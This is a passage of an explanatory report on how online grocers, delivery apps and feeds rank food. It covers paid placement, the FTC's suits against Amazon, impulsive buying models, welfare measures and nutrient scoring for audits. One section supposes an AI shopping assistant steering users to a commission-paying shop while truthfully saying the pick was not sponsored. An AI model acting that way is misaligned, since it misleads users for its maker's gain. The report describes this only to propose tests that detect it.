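The formula has no separate term for the shopper. Li and colleagues use GMV to represent the user's experience because, they argue, it reflects whether people click, whether they buy and how they weigh price against quality. This is a reasonable first approximation for products such as phone chargers, but for food it treats higher biscuit sales as a better experience for the shopper.

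### The allegations against Amazon

In September 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition and consumer regulator, and 17 states sued Amazon for illegally maintaining a monopoly. Among other things, the FTC alleges that Amazon replaced relevant unpaid results with advertisements and deliberately increased the number of "junk ads".

The details, summarised in *Amazon designed its algorithm at Jeff Bezos's urging* (Ivanova, 2023), came out that November, when the FTC removed some redactions from its complaint. Amazon used the word "defect" for an advertisement with little or no relevance to the search. According to the FTC, Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, told executives at a key meeting to "accept more defects", and the number of advertisements per mobile search rose fivefold within a year. Senior executives allegedly gave guidance that guardrails such as search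 relevance should not constrain advertising. Marketing Dive reports that an advertisement for buck urine appeared in a sponsored place meant for water bottles.

For a reviewer, the FTC's most useful allegation is that advertising brought in more revenue than Amazon lost by making shopping worse. This is the biscuit example on a very large scale. If the allegation is true, Amazon measured both the gain and the loss and went ahead. Marketing Dive reports that, according to the FTC, Amazon eventually added a "cost of defect" to its auction to improve revenue.

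Amazon's spokesman, Tim Doyle, called the account "grossly misleading and taken out of context" and said that customer feedback is consistently positive. He also cited research by the firm Kantar in which most consumers found Amazon's advertising relevant and useful. Both sides could be partly right. The FTC chose its quotations to win a case, and people can find most advertisements useful even if a growing number are junk.

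No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. A judge has dismissed part of the suit, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Judge Partially Dismisses FTC Suit Claiming Amazon Illegally Maintains Monopoly Power*. A judge without a jury is due to try the rest in Seattle on 29 March 2027. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that both sides filed answers on 25 November 2026 and that replies are due on 23 December. The trial date may still change, because Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether to postpone it.

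The trial may not settle much about junk advertisements, because the arguments Rhodes describes are mostly about Amazon's pricing rules. The FTC says, for instance, that since 2015 Amazon has disqualified offers from the Buy Box, a critical route to sales on its product pages, if it finds the same seller offering a lower price elsewhere. Amazon says the rules are about customer trust. If the FTC is right, a seller can lose a prominent place because of what it charges on another website, and no reviewer would discover this from a relevance score.

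The 2023 suit, about what shoppers saw, is easy to confuse with a later one about what advertisers paid. On 31 August 2026 the FTC (2026) and 22 states accused Amazon of deceiving its advertisers. According to Chain Store Age's *FTC, states sue Amazon, alleging company misled advertisers* (2026), the suit alleges that Amazon told businesses they would pay one cent more than the second-placed bidder, but charged winners their own bid about 80% of the time. Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions* puts the alleged overcharge at more than $20 billion. Amazon denies the claim and says that no advertiser ever pays more than it bid.

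### The case for paid placement

Amazon (2026) makes a surprisingly good case for advertising in its reply to the August suit. It says its early search results favoured products with many good reviews, clicks and purchases, which became so entrenched that new products could not get through, even when they were more useful. For example, people who searched for phone cables saw old best-selling cables until advertising showed them portable chargers, which then became popular.

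The feedback loop that position bias creates is a real problem, but advertising is only one way to address it. Uber's exploration bonus also helped new restaurants, without requiring them to bid. An auction helps new products whose makers have money, and established brands can bid too. A small producer of bean chilli may do worse under an auction than under a free trial period near the top of the page.

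A company that makes this argument can easily test it by counting how many sponsored places go to products launched in the past year and checking whether those products still sell after the advertising stops. If most of the places go to leading brands of crisps, the discovery argument is weak.

Amazon also says that relevance matters far more than money in its auctions. About 92% of the advertisements it places are not from the highest bidder, and it estimates that shoppers are 58% more likely to see advertisements for products they would consider than if the highest bid decided. This is probably an improvement, and the muesli example shows why Amazon would want it. But the estimate only compares Amazon's auctions with a worse way of choosing advertisements. To find out whether advertising helps shoppers, one would have to compare the page with one that has no advertisements.

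The other argument is that advertising pays for low prices. A grocer that earns $1.20 per basket from brands can charge $1.20 less for the food, and strong competition would push it to do so. Lai's remark about offsetting losses suggests that some of the money is used this way.

However, the brands have to cover the cost of advertising. If a granola maker pays 10 cents a click and one click in five leads to a sale, advertising costs it 50 cents for each packet sold this way. It can accept a lower profit, cut other marketing or raise the price. The FTC alleges that Amazon's combined fees take close to half of many sellers' revenue and that shoppers pay higher prices as a result. Amazon replies that the August complaint cites no evidence of higher consumer prices, and that the average cost per click for its sponsored search advertisements stayed flat from 2019 to 2024 after adjusting for inflation.

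Neither side's figures show whether advertising makes food cheaper or more expensive, though both are plausible. Sellers' costs can rise even when the cost per click is flat, if they have to buy more clicks. Settling the question would require data on how shelf prices change, including those of brands that do not advertise, when a shop sells more of its page to advertisers.

### Food marketing in social feeds

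Many people see food advertising before they open a shopping app. A social feed funded by advertising usually ranks posts by predicted engagement, because people who stay longer see more advertisements. It chooses the advertisements much as a shop does, by combining what the advertiser will pay with the chance of a response. A brand can also pay an influencer to post about its product, and the feed then ranks that post as ordinary content, by predicted engagement alone.

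Greenthal and colleagues cite a study in which 72% of children and adolescents were exposed to food and drink advertising on social media apps. The most common advertisements were for fast-food restaurants, sugary drinks, and sweets and chocolate. The 72% figure does not measure how much of this exposure came from the ranking. A child might see a burger advertisement because the system predicted a click, the burger chain bought a large audience, or a friend shared it.

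Labels are especially unreliable on influencers' posts. In 2023 the FTC sent warning letters to two trade groups, the American Beverage Association and the Canadian Sugar Institute, and to 12 nutrition influencers. The influencers' posts promoted the safety of the sweetener aspartame or of sugary products without properly disclosing that they were paid advertising.

Official American monitoring of food marketing to children is badly out of date. Greenthal and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the FTC had last published a report on it in 2012, using data from 2009. The FTC can demand new figures from food companies. Until it does, outsiders must rely mostly on small studies that record what appears on children's screens, and these cannot show what anyone paid.

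### Assistants that recommend or buy

An AI shopping assistant answers requests such as "find me a healthy breakfast for under $5", and some can also place the order. Users may pay for the assistant through a subscription, or it may earn money from shop commissions, advertising or a combination of these. A shop may also run its own assistant to sell more.

A commission can create a conflict of interest even if nobody buys an advertisement. Suppose two shops sell the same oats. One charges $3.00 and pays no commission, and the other charges $3.30 and pays 8%. If an assistant sends the user to the second shop, its maker earns 26 cents and the user pays 30 cents more. The maker could still truthfully say that the recommendation was not sponsored.

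The order of products also matters more with an assistant than on a page. On a page, some shoppers still look at the third product, so anyone who dislikes the sponsored one can find another. If an assistant names only one product, or buys it without asking, second place is worth almost nothing. In the formula above, a small change in α would then move all the sales from the oats to the biscuit.

Assistants are easier to test than people because a reviewer can give one the same request hundreds of times. The reviewer can build copies of a shop that are identical except for one thing, such as which product carries a commission or a "sponsored" label, and count what the assistant picks. If it picks oats over biscuits 80% of the time when neither pays a commission, but 50% when the biscuits do, payment has changed the advice. The reviewer should test the assistant with its maker's real instructions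 and commercial data in place, since the underlying model might show no such bias without them.

The maker of a recommendation system should disclose who pays, how much, and whether the ranking uses that information. Saying "We rank by relevance" is not enough. Amazon's advertising system also ranks partly by relevance, which Amazon defines partly as how likely a shopper is to engage with the product.

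### What a reviewer should ask for

Labelling comes first because an outsider can check it. SOC, a federation of American labour unions, argued in its *Complaint against Amazon.com, Inc. for unlawful deception under Section 5* (2021), filed with the FTC, that Amazon's search pages gave the overall impression of unpaid results when advertisements dominated them. That overall impression is the right thing to test. A reviewer can show people real pages and ask them to point to every paid placement. Placements under cooperative marketing agreements should count too, but only the contracts will reveal them.

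The share of places sold can understate how much attention advertisers have bought. Suppose a phone screen shows five products with viewing weights of 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two are sponsored. Advertisers have bought 40% of the places but 64% of the attention, because 1.6 ÷ 2.5 is 0.64. A company will prefer to quote the first figure. The reviewer should ask for both, broken down by type of food, since a low average could hide a category, such as snacks, in which nearly everything near the top is paid for.

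An internal reviewer can also have the engineers produce the same page in three ways:

- as shoppers see it now
- with the same number of sponsored places, filled by the products that would win if the fees counted for nothing
- with no sponsored places, so that the unpaid results move up

Comparing the first two shows how the fees change the choice of products, and the third shows the effect of having advertisements at all. The company can rebuild old pages from logs to compare what shoppers would have seen, but to learn what they would have bought, it needs an A/B test in which some shoppers see no advertisements.

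Advertising may influence even a page without advertisements, because sales from sponsored positions can enter the model's training data. The reviewer should ask whether the model learns from these sales and, if so, how the engineers correct for the effect of a product's position on its sales. Without that correction, past advertising spending still influences the unpaid results.

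## Judging whether more buying means better-off shoppers

A supermarket that sells no advertising and ranks products purely by how likely each customer is to buy them could still leave its customers worse off. Its engineers would probably disagree, arguing that people buy what they want. This argument relies on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they prefer. If the assumption holds, a rise in orders is good for customers as well as for the shop.

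Research on recommender systems mostly assumes that more buying means better-off shoppers. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) argue that the field still treats people's behaviour as the truth about what they want.

The assumption that more buying means better-off shoppers is often right. Someone who has bought the same coffee every week for five years almost certainly likes it. Purchases that people later regret are harder to judge, because they look the same in a sales log.

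### A model of not being able to stop

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes the host will move it out of reach.

Their model concerns media use, such as scrolling through posts or videos. It splits the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2", and has four quantities:

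- **v** is the average value of an item to system 2.
- **W** is the value of whatever else the user could have done instead of looking at that item.
- **q** is the chance, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
- **p** is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

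A visit has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the user looks at 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once system 2 has had enough, system 1 may keep going for another p/(1 − p) items on average. The user gets nothing from these and loses W on each. Therefore

benefit of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

System 2 decides whether to visit at all, knowing roughly how the visit will go. It does so only while (v − W)/(1 − q) exceeds pW/(1 − p). With W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, the first term is 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5, and the results are:

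| p | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.50 |
| 0.3 | 5.4 | 2.07 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.50 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | None, because the user stays away | 0 |

The visit stops being worthwhile when p/(1 − p) reaches 2.5, at a p of about 0.71. If a platform raised p in small steps, visits would grow from 5 items to nearly 7.5, and then the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the value of p that gives the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit.

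This can happen without anyone at the platform intending it. The platform records how long visits last but not how much they benefit users, and better content can also lengthen visits. If p is zero and better content raises q from 0.8 to about 0.83, the average visit grows to 6 items and its benefit rises to 3. An A/B test would show the same 6 items in the row where p is 0.5, although the benefit there is only half as large. In practice users also differ, so they would not all quit at once, and the platform might see only a slow loss of customers with many possible causes.

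Making items more moreish, as good cooking does, can benefit users up to a point, because items that are hard to resist may also be more enjoyable. If v rises steadily from 1.5 to 2 as p goes from 0 to 1, the user's benefit is highest at a p of about 0.37. Sessions are longest at a p of about 0.82, where the benefit has fallen back to zero.

### How far the model carries over to food

Kleinberg and colleagues use crisps and salad as analogies and have no data on food shopping. Their model fits a late-night delivery app best, because the customer chooses quickly, eats within the hour and sees another prompt at the checkout. One could treat p as the chance that the customer adds a dessert without really deciding to. The model fits a weekly grocery order less well. People often order groceries days before they eat them and can see the running total, so system 2 has more time to override an impulse.

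The harm in the model is also easier to notice, because users who stay too long can tell that they are wasting time, and so they eventually quit. Shoppers don't notice the slow harm from too much salt, so a food app could keep raising p without ever seeing the drop in use that a media platform could take as a warning.

Whether a recommendation benefits the customer is in one respect easier to judge for food than for media. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that restaurants know the nutritional content of what they sell, whereas a media platform usually can't observe what a video is worth to the person watching. A supermarket can likewise look up how much sugar is in its biscuits, even though it may not know which customers regret buying them.

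### Shoppers who changed their minds

The best test of inconsistent food preferences is Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger's *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (2020). They ran a free delivery service for 389 customers of grocery shops in low-income areas of Chicago and Los Angeles, without telling them it was an experiment. Each customer had a budget and chose from 20 foods for delivery a week later. The delivery person brought the order, along with some other foods the customer wasn't expecting, and offered up to four exchanges.

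Of these customers, 46% exchanged at least one item. The new baskets contained fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories, mostly from fat. Customers could have ordered any of these baskets a week earlier, so a wider choice on the day cannot explain the change. Some people's weeks probably didn't go as they expected, but that would not easily explain why the exchanges tended to add fat.

In later weeks, customers could give up the right to make exchanges, and 53% did. Those who had made exchanges in the first week were less likely to give up that right (44%) than those who had not (60%). Offering this commitment had no statistically detectable effect on the food people ended up with. These results are discouraging for optional tools such as a button that hides snacks, because the people who need them most may be the least likely to use them.

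*Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money* (Zeidler, 2024) found less of a problem. In 3,666 lunch choices at a college canteen, people balanced healthier dishes against less healthy ones, and their choices of whole meals showed no inconsistency over time. A reviewer should therefore look at whole baskets, since a pudding may be part of a sensible plan. However, Zeidler's results on commitment resemble those of Sadoff and colleagues. People who already exercised self-control chose to commit, while those who declined gave extra weight to immediate pleasure.

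Neither experiment changed a ranking, but Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) did so in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, using news articles instead of food. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various articles and how much they would ideally want to, then trained one model to predict each answer. They gave 6,488 new people one recommendation each, based on predicted actual wants, based on predicted ideal wants, or chosen at random. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models recommended different articles. All figures except those in the first row are averages on a seven-point scale.

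| | Based on actual wants | Based on ideal wants |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt that their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

A company that looked only at clicks would reject the second version, even though people said they would pay about 19% more for it. Both versions beat a random article on every measure, so even ordinary personalisation helped. But these answers concern a single article, and reading one worthwhile article is much easier than eating healthy or sustainable dinners for a month.

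### What better matches are worth

Economists often measure the benefit to shoppers as consumer surplus, which is the most a person would have paid for a product minus its price. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, by Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, uses a large randomised experiment at Wayfair, an American online furniture retailer. Shoppers who saw personalised rankings searched more and bought more than those who saw a list of bestsellers. Their consumer surplus also rose substantially, even though the algorithm put some weight on profit.

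Wayfair also provides the nearest thing to a large-scale measure of regret. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports a two-year experiment with 9 million customers. Those with personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Zuber works for Wayfair, but the result on returns is hard to dismiss because sending back furniture takes a lot of effort. Food has no good equivalent, since people complain about food that has spoiled but don't return food they regret eating.

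Theory gives good reasons to expect gains in food as well. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) shows that personalisation is most valuable where tastes differ widely. When supply is limited, as in a small restaurant's kitchen, a single public ranking only affects who gets the best options, while personal recommendations can raise the average customer's welfare.

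Changes that raise a shop's revenue can also benefit its shoppers. Using data from the travel site Expedia, Compiani (2023) estimated that a different ranking would increase both revenue and consumer surplus compared with Expedia's own.

Sellers may take back some of shoppers' gain by raising prices. Kaye estimated that personalised hotel recommendations raise consumer surplus if prices stay the same. But according to Schleef's (2026) summary of Kaye's work in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, hotels that reach better-matched guests find it profitable to charge more, which cancels the benefit. *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing* finds a similar risk when software sets the prices.

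For food, the larger problem with consumer surplus is that it normally relies on revealed preference. A customer who sees a picture of a $5 tub of ice cream at ten in the evening might pay up to $6 for it, but the same customer might have paid at most $3 when planning the week's food on Sunday. The purchase brings a surplus of $1 by the evening valuation and a loss of $2 by Sunday's, and sales data from the evening reflect only the surplus. These studies are therefore good evidence that recommenders help people find sofas and hotel rooms they like, but weak evidence about food that people are trying to eat less of.

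### What shoppers say about ordering groceries online

Droulers and Lacoste-Badie (2025), in *Understanding the influence of online grocery shopping on consumers' choice of products*, interviewed 34 people in France. Most used a list that the shop had generated from their last order or most frequent purchases, and they liked the time it saved. One woman used to spend every Saturday morning in the supermarket and now orders on her phone during her lunch break.

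Many also said that the lists led them to keep buying the same things. The same woman sometimes goes two months without adding anything new. Others, like the mother who ordered five bunches of bananas when she wanted five bananas, stuck to familiar products because they feared mistakes. Several started buying less fresh food, and some replaced it with processed food, such as smoked salmon or tinned fish instead of fresh fish.

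*Healthier options tend to get lost in the noise of online* (Bennett, Driessen and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 16 parents and carers in Australia, most of whom found it harder to buy healthy food online than in a shop. They said that discounts and "Have you forgotten?" prompts at the checkout were mostly for unhealthy products, and that nutritional information was hard to find and sometimes too small to read on a phone.

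But shoppers in both countries also said they made fewer impulse purchases online. Several Australians found it easier to keep to a budget because they could watch the total and remove things, although some spent more because they had time to browse. One French shopper no longer picks up a pizza just because it is there, and another no longer picks up small peppers or dried tomatoes.

The purchase data are mixed in much the same way. Chintala, Liaukonytė and Yang (2024), in *Browsing the Aisles or Browsing the App?*, compared about two million shopping trips in shops and on Instacart. The Instacart baskets had 13% fewer fresh vegetables, but also up to 7% fewer impulse purchases such as sweets and crisps. A household's successive Instacart baskets shared more than twice as many items as its successive shop baskets.

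Droulers and Lacoste-Badie also summarise two earlier studies. In one, customers of a large European retailer chose relatively fewer unhealthy products online, possibly because products such as chocolate are less tempting in pictures than in person. The other followed 25,000 households and found no consistent change in how healthy their purchases were.

None of this evidence isolates the recommender's effect. Online shoppers also can't smell the bread or squeeze an avocado, and some who put few vegetables in their online basket buy them at a market. There are too few interviews to show how common these experiences are, but they suggest that saved lists deserve as much attention as the more sophisticated parts of the page.

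### The objection to steering

People who enjoy fatty food have not necessarily made a mistake. Most adults know roughly what is in a doughnut, and 54% of the customers in the delivery experiment exchanged nothing when they had the chance. Someone may reasonably decide that decades of good cheese are worth a slightly higher risk of heart disease, and a system that finds the cheese quickly is useful to that person.

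Some of the Australian shoppers made this objection themselves. A few thought eating well is a person's own responsibility, and one said that "you can't really force stuff on people". Most still saw a role for government in restricting the promotion of unhealthy food. They also distrusted supermarkets' ideas of what is healthy because of the shops' relationships with suppliers, which seems sensible given that brands pay for places on the page.

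Sadoff and colleagues estimated what would happen if everyone had to order in advance and could not change their orders. The rule would affect about 45% of people. It would leave about 15% of all customers worse off judged by their advance preferences, and about 30% worse off judged by their preferences on the day. A rule that applied only to people who clearly lose by making exchanges would affect about 20% and leave between 0.2% and 7% worse off. This narrower rule would harm far fewer people, but a company could apply it only if it knew which customers had weak self-control, and it may be unwise to give that information to a company that sells crisps.

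The reply to the charge of paternalism is that no ranking is neutral, because the company has to put something at the top. Alphabetical order favours apples over yoghurt, price order favours cheap products, and a list of bestsellers favours whatever earlier pages showed first.

This is correct, but some kinds of steering are more acceptable than others. Removing crisps from the shop overrides the customer's choice, while moving them down the page leaves the choice open, although fewer people will buy them because of position bias. Ranking by a goal that the customer has set and can change is hard to call paternalistic. Khambatta and colleagues similarly argue that ordinary nudges require somebody to decide what is best for everyone, while a system that learns each person's ideals does not.

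### Three standards that can conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from using "better off" in different senses. Satisfaction now means how much the shopper enjoys the food and the shopping. Considered goals are what the shopper would choose on reflection, for any reason, including money, religion, family or the climate. Later health is the effect on illness and length of life, whether or not the shopper cares about it. Some illustrative cases show how these can come apart:

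| Recommendation | Satisfaction now | Considered goals | Later health |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third takeaway burger for someone who meant to cook this week | High | Against them | Probably worse |
| A cake for a child's birthday party | High | In line with them | Hardly affected |
| A very low-calorie shake for someone who wants to lose weight fast | Low | In line with them | Possibly worse |
| Bread with less salt that tastes the same, for someone who never thinks about salt | Unchanged | Unaffected | Slightly better |

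Kleinberg and colleagues choose between these standards by assuming that system 2's preferences are the person's real ones. Sadoff and colleagues note that economists usually do the same, simply by tradition. In Sadoff and colleagues' data, the typical customer who made exchanges was about 5% worse off judged by their preferences the week before, and about 5% better off judged by their preferences on the day of the exchange. A third estimate used only the foods that customers never exchanged. By that measure, half of the people who made exchanges were worse off, so the impulsive choice was not always the mistaken one.

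A company that promises personal recommendations should probably be judged first by its customers' considered goals, because this respects what people want without treating every impulse as a wish. Those goals are not enough on their own, because people cannot set a goal about a risk they have never heard of. A public-health agency has good reason to look at later health as well. In either case, the reviewer should name the standard before seeing the results, so that the company cannot pick whichever measure improved.

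### What a reviewer can measure

**Delayed satisfaction** is the easiest measure to add. The app asks customers, a day or a week after the meal, whether they are glad they ordered it. For example, ranking A might bring 1,000 orders, with 70% of customers glad the next day, while ranking B brings 920 orders, with 80% glad. B brings 8% fewer orders, but 736 meals that customers are glad they ordered instead of 700, and 184 disappointing ones instead of 300. Poor response put Uber off satisfaction surveys, but this is less of a problem if the reviewer pays a random sample of customers to answer.

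**Regret** requires a comparison with what the person would otherwise have done. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) proposes two tests for suggested outings and tries them in a simulation. The first is whether the user is likely to gain anything after costs, and the second is how far the suggestion falls short of the user's own best alternative. A $15 takeaway worth $18 to the customer passes the first test, with a gain of $3. If the customer could have made a $2 plate of pasta worth $10 to them, they would have gained $8, so the regret is $5. The reviewer can ask people what they would have eaten instead, though their answers will be rough.

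**Stated goals** are what customers say they want to buy more or less of over the next few months, collected in a survey that also offers "no change" as an answer. The reviewer can then calculate what share of the products at the top of the page fits each customer's answers. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) recommends such surveys for social media because clicks mostly record fast reactions.

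*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) suggests that behaviour over a longer period can also help. A grocer could compare what customers add to their baskets days ahead with what they add in the last hour before the order closes. If the late additions are mostly sweets, and customers say the next week that they wish they had left them out, the shop has fairly good evidence of a conflict between what customers buy and what they want on reflection. Late additions alone prove little, since people also add things they forgot earlier, such as milk.

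**Use of controls** means giving customers a setting, such as fewer snacks on the page, and seeing how many keep it on. If many do, the old page was probably not what they wanted. Low use is much harder to interpret. In Schleef's laboratory experiment, people chose from lists of small gambles with prizes of up to $10. One algorithm ranked the gambles only by the participant's taste for risk, and the other also favoured gambles that were cheap for the platform. After ten rounds with each, participants could pay for a better chance of getting the first algorithm in the final rounds. On average they were willing to pay, but the amount had little to do with how much they stood to gain. If people cannot judge what they stand to gain after twenty rounds of a simple game, a supermarket should not treat an unused setting as proof that its customers are happy with the default.

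## Measuring how healthy the recommended food is

Heart disease takes years to develop, so reviewers who care about later health usually measure how healthy the food shown on a page is instead. They choose a way to score food, decide whose pages to look at, record what appears and where, and compare the result with everything the shop sells. Most published audits skip the comparison, which makes it hard to tell whether a bad result comes from the recommendations or from the shop's range.

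### Scoring one product

A nutrient profiling model is a formula that scores a food's healthiness from its composition. The Ofcom model takes its name from the British broadcasting regulator, which used it to decide which foods companies could advertise around children's television. It gives a product up to 10 points for each of four things that people should limit, and takes off up to 5 points for each of three things that count in its favour. Here is the calculation for an illustrative chocolate cereal:

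| | Amount per 100 g | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1,600 kJ | 4 |
| Saturated fat | 1.5 g | 1 |
| Sugar | 25 g | 5 |
| Sodium | 200 mg | 2 |
| Subtotal | | 12 |
| Fruit, vegetables and nuts | 0% | 0 |
| Fibre | 5 g | −5 |
| Protein | 8.5 g | −5, but not allowed here |
| Score | | 7 |

The protein doesn't count because a product whose first four rows add up to 11 or more can use its protein points only if it is more than 80% fruit, vegetables and nuts. A food that scores 4 or more is "less healthy", so this cereal fails.

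Now suppose the manufacturer cuts the sugar to 17 g. The sugar points drop from 5 to 3, which lowers the subtotal to 10. The protein now counts, and the score falls from 7 to 0. With a fairly small change in the recipe, the product has gone from clearly failing to comfortably passing. An auditor should therefore check how many products lie close to a threshold before drawing conclusions from a small difference between two shops.

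A higher Ofcom score means a less healthy food. This confuses people, so researchers often double the score and subtract the result from 70. On this scale, the original cereal gets 56, the new one gets 70, and a food needs at least 64 to pass.

Two other common scores derive from the same model. Nutri-Score, which France and several other European countries use on packaging, converts the points into a grade from A to E. The Health Star Rating, which the Australian and New Zealand governments endorse, runs from half a star to five stars and has separate tables for products such as cheese and oil. Researchers usually count 3.5 stars or more as healthy.

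Whether food counts as healthy can depend on the scoring method. *Exploring the marketing and healthiness of food products* (2026) looked at promotions on the websites and apps of South Africa's five major food retailers. Of the 307 products examined, 89.9% would need at least one warning on the front of the packet under the country's draft labelling rules. Yet 96.8% of the products assessed passed the Australian and New Zealand model for deciding which foods may carry health claims. The second percentage may not cover all 307 products, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the model uses a points system in which fibre or protein can offset sugar, which the warning rules don't allow.

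### The dispute over ultra-processed food

The NOVA classification is based almost entirely on how food is processed, which none of these formulas measures. It sorts food into four groups: unprocessed or minimally processed food, cooking ingredients such as oil and sugar, processed food such as cheese, and ultra-processed food, which typically contains industrial ingredients such as flavourings, emulsifiers and sweeteners.

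The two approaches often give different results. Diet cola passes the Ofcom model because it contains almost nothing that the model penalises, but NOVA classes it as ultra-processed, its worst group. Olive oil fails the Ofcom model on energy and saturated fat, but it isn't ultra-processed. A sliced wholemeal loaf with an emulsifier usually passes the Ofcom model, but NOVA classes it as ultra-processed.

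NOVA's supporters point to many large studies in which people who eat more ultra-processed food have worse health. They also cite a 2019 trial at the US National Institutes of Health, in which 20 adults spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on a minimally processed one. The meals on offer contained the same amounts of sugar, fat, fibre and salt, but people ate about 500 calories a day more on the ultra-processed diet. If that holds more widely, a score based only on nutrients misses something that affects how much people eat.

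Critics reply that the ultra-processed group is too broad. It puts wholemeal bread and fortified cereal alongside sweets, and two trained people can classify the same ready meal differently. The large studies cannot fully separate the effects of processing from those of income, smoking, or the salt and sugar that ultra-processed food tends to contain. The trial was short, and people may have eaten more because the food was softer and quicker to eat. If so, a soft but minimally processed meal might have the same effect.

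Both sides have a point, but an auditor doesn't need to settle the matter if they report a nutrient score and the share of ultra-processed products separately, and choose both measures before seeing the data. Combining the two makes the result hard to interpret, as the *Retail Assessment 2025* (2025) by the Access to Nutrition initiative (ATNi) shows. It assessed nearly 20,000 own-brand products from 18 retailers in six countries. By Health Star Rating, 41% were "healthier", meaning they had 3.5 stars or more. But 86% were unhealthy by a second test, which a product fails if it is high in fat, sugar or salt, or if it contains colours, flavours or sweeteners, which are treated as a sign of ultra-processing. If the two figures cover the same products, at least 27% of them are "healthier" by the first test and still fail the second. A reader can't tell how many of these fail because of an additive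 and how many because of stricter limits on salt.

### Whose page to look at

A recommender shows different people different pages, so an audit needs a sample of users as well as a sample of food. Most audits avoid having to sample users by using a shopper with no history. For an audit of Australia's two largest online supermarkets, Woolworths and Coles, researchers set up new accounts and cleared the browser's history each time. This method is easy to repeat and shows what a new customer sees, but not what customers see once they have built up a history, which they soon do.

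An auditor can see personalised pages by asking real customers to share theirs, or by building up test accounts that buy different kinds of food for several weeks. The sample should cover groups that eat differently. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2025) found in *Cyber Food Swamps* that, on one of China's largest delivery platforms, fast food made up 34.8% of orders by Beijing users under 25 and 24.8% of orders by those over 40. The share was 33% for men and 25% for women. A sample of mainly male students will therefore make the app look less healthy than it is.

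The choice of location also matters, because stock and delivery areas vary. The Australian auditors randomly chose one well-off and one disadvantaged suburb in each of Sydney, Melbourne and Brisbane. Unhealthy products made up 45% of what the shops promoted in the disadvantaged suburbs and 43% in the well-off ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Weighting by position

For each product the auditor records the page, the position, the type of recommendation and whether it carries a "sponsored" label. A plain average of the health scores would treat the top of the page and the bottom as equally important, which position bias makes unrealistic. The exposure-weighted average corrects for this:

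exposure-weighted score = sum of (viewing weight × health score) ÷ sum of viewing weights.

Suppose a phone screen shows five snacks with viewing weights of 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the snacks have 1.5, 2, 4, 4.5 and 3 stars respectively. The plain average is 3 stars. The weighted sum is 1.5 + 1.2 + 1.6 + 1.35 + 0.6 = 6.25, and the weights add up to 2.5, so the exposure-weighted score is 2.5 stars. Sorted from healthiest to least healthy, the same snacks would score 3.6. In the reverse order they would score 2.4, so the original order is close to the worst possible.

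A company can measure the weights by shuffling pages, as Uber did. An outsider usually has to use weights from a similar page, and should show how much the result changes with other plausible weights.

The next step is to compare the page with the full catalogue. If all the snacks in the shop average 2.7 stars, the system in this example picked slightly healthier products than a random draw would have (3 against 2.7) but put them in an unhealthy order (2.5). A reviewer who had only the final figure would miss that the selection itself was healthier than average.

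At least two baselines are reasonable. A plain average over the catalogue gives 40 flavours of crisps 40 times the weight of one bag of carrots. An average weighted by sales is closer to what people buy, but past rankings have influenced those sales. I would be suspicious of any audit that reported only the baseline that made the recommendations look healthier.

### Why a basket is harder to score

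An audit of what people buy, rather than what they see, has to score whole baskets. *Effect of food swap recommendations on the healthfulness and carbon footprint*, a 2026 trial with 1,201 American adults, used the average Ofcom score of the items, on the scale where higher is better. This is simple, but it ignores quantity. Take an illustrative basket with a kilogram of carrots (84 points), a 500 g loaf (70) and a 100 g bar of chocolate (20):

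| How the items count | Basket score |
|---|---|
| Equally | 58 |
| By weight | 76 |
| By calories, with 400 for the carrots, 1,200 for the loaf and 530 for the chocolate | 60 |

Weighting foods by mass makes a basket look healthier if it contains a lot of watery vegetables or diet cola. Weighting by calories better reflects where people get their energy, but it gives diet cola no weight.

A product's score is also a poor guide to how people use it. A bottle of olive oil may last two months and help someone eat a lot of salad. A basket of only apples would get an excellent score but be a poor diet. A delivery order might feed one person or five, so it can't be used to estimate one person's salt intake. Basket scores are best for comparing similar groups of customers who are each shown a different ranking, since these problems then affect both groups about equally.

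### The American scorecard

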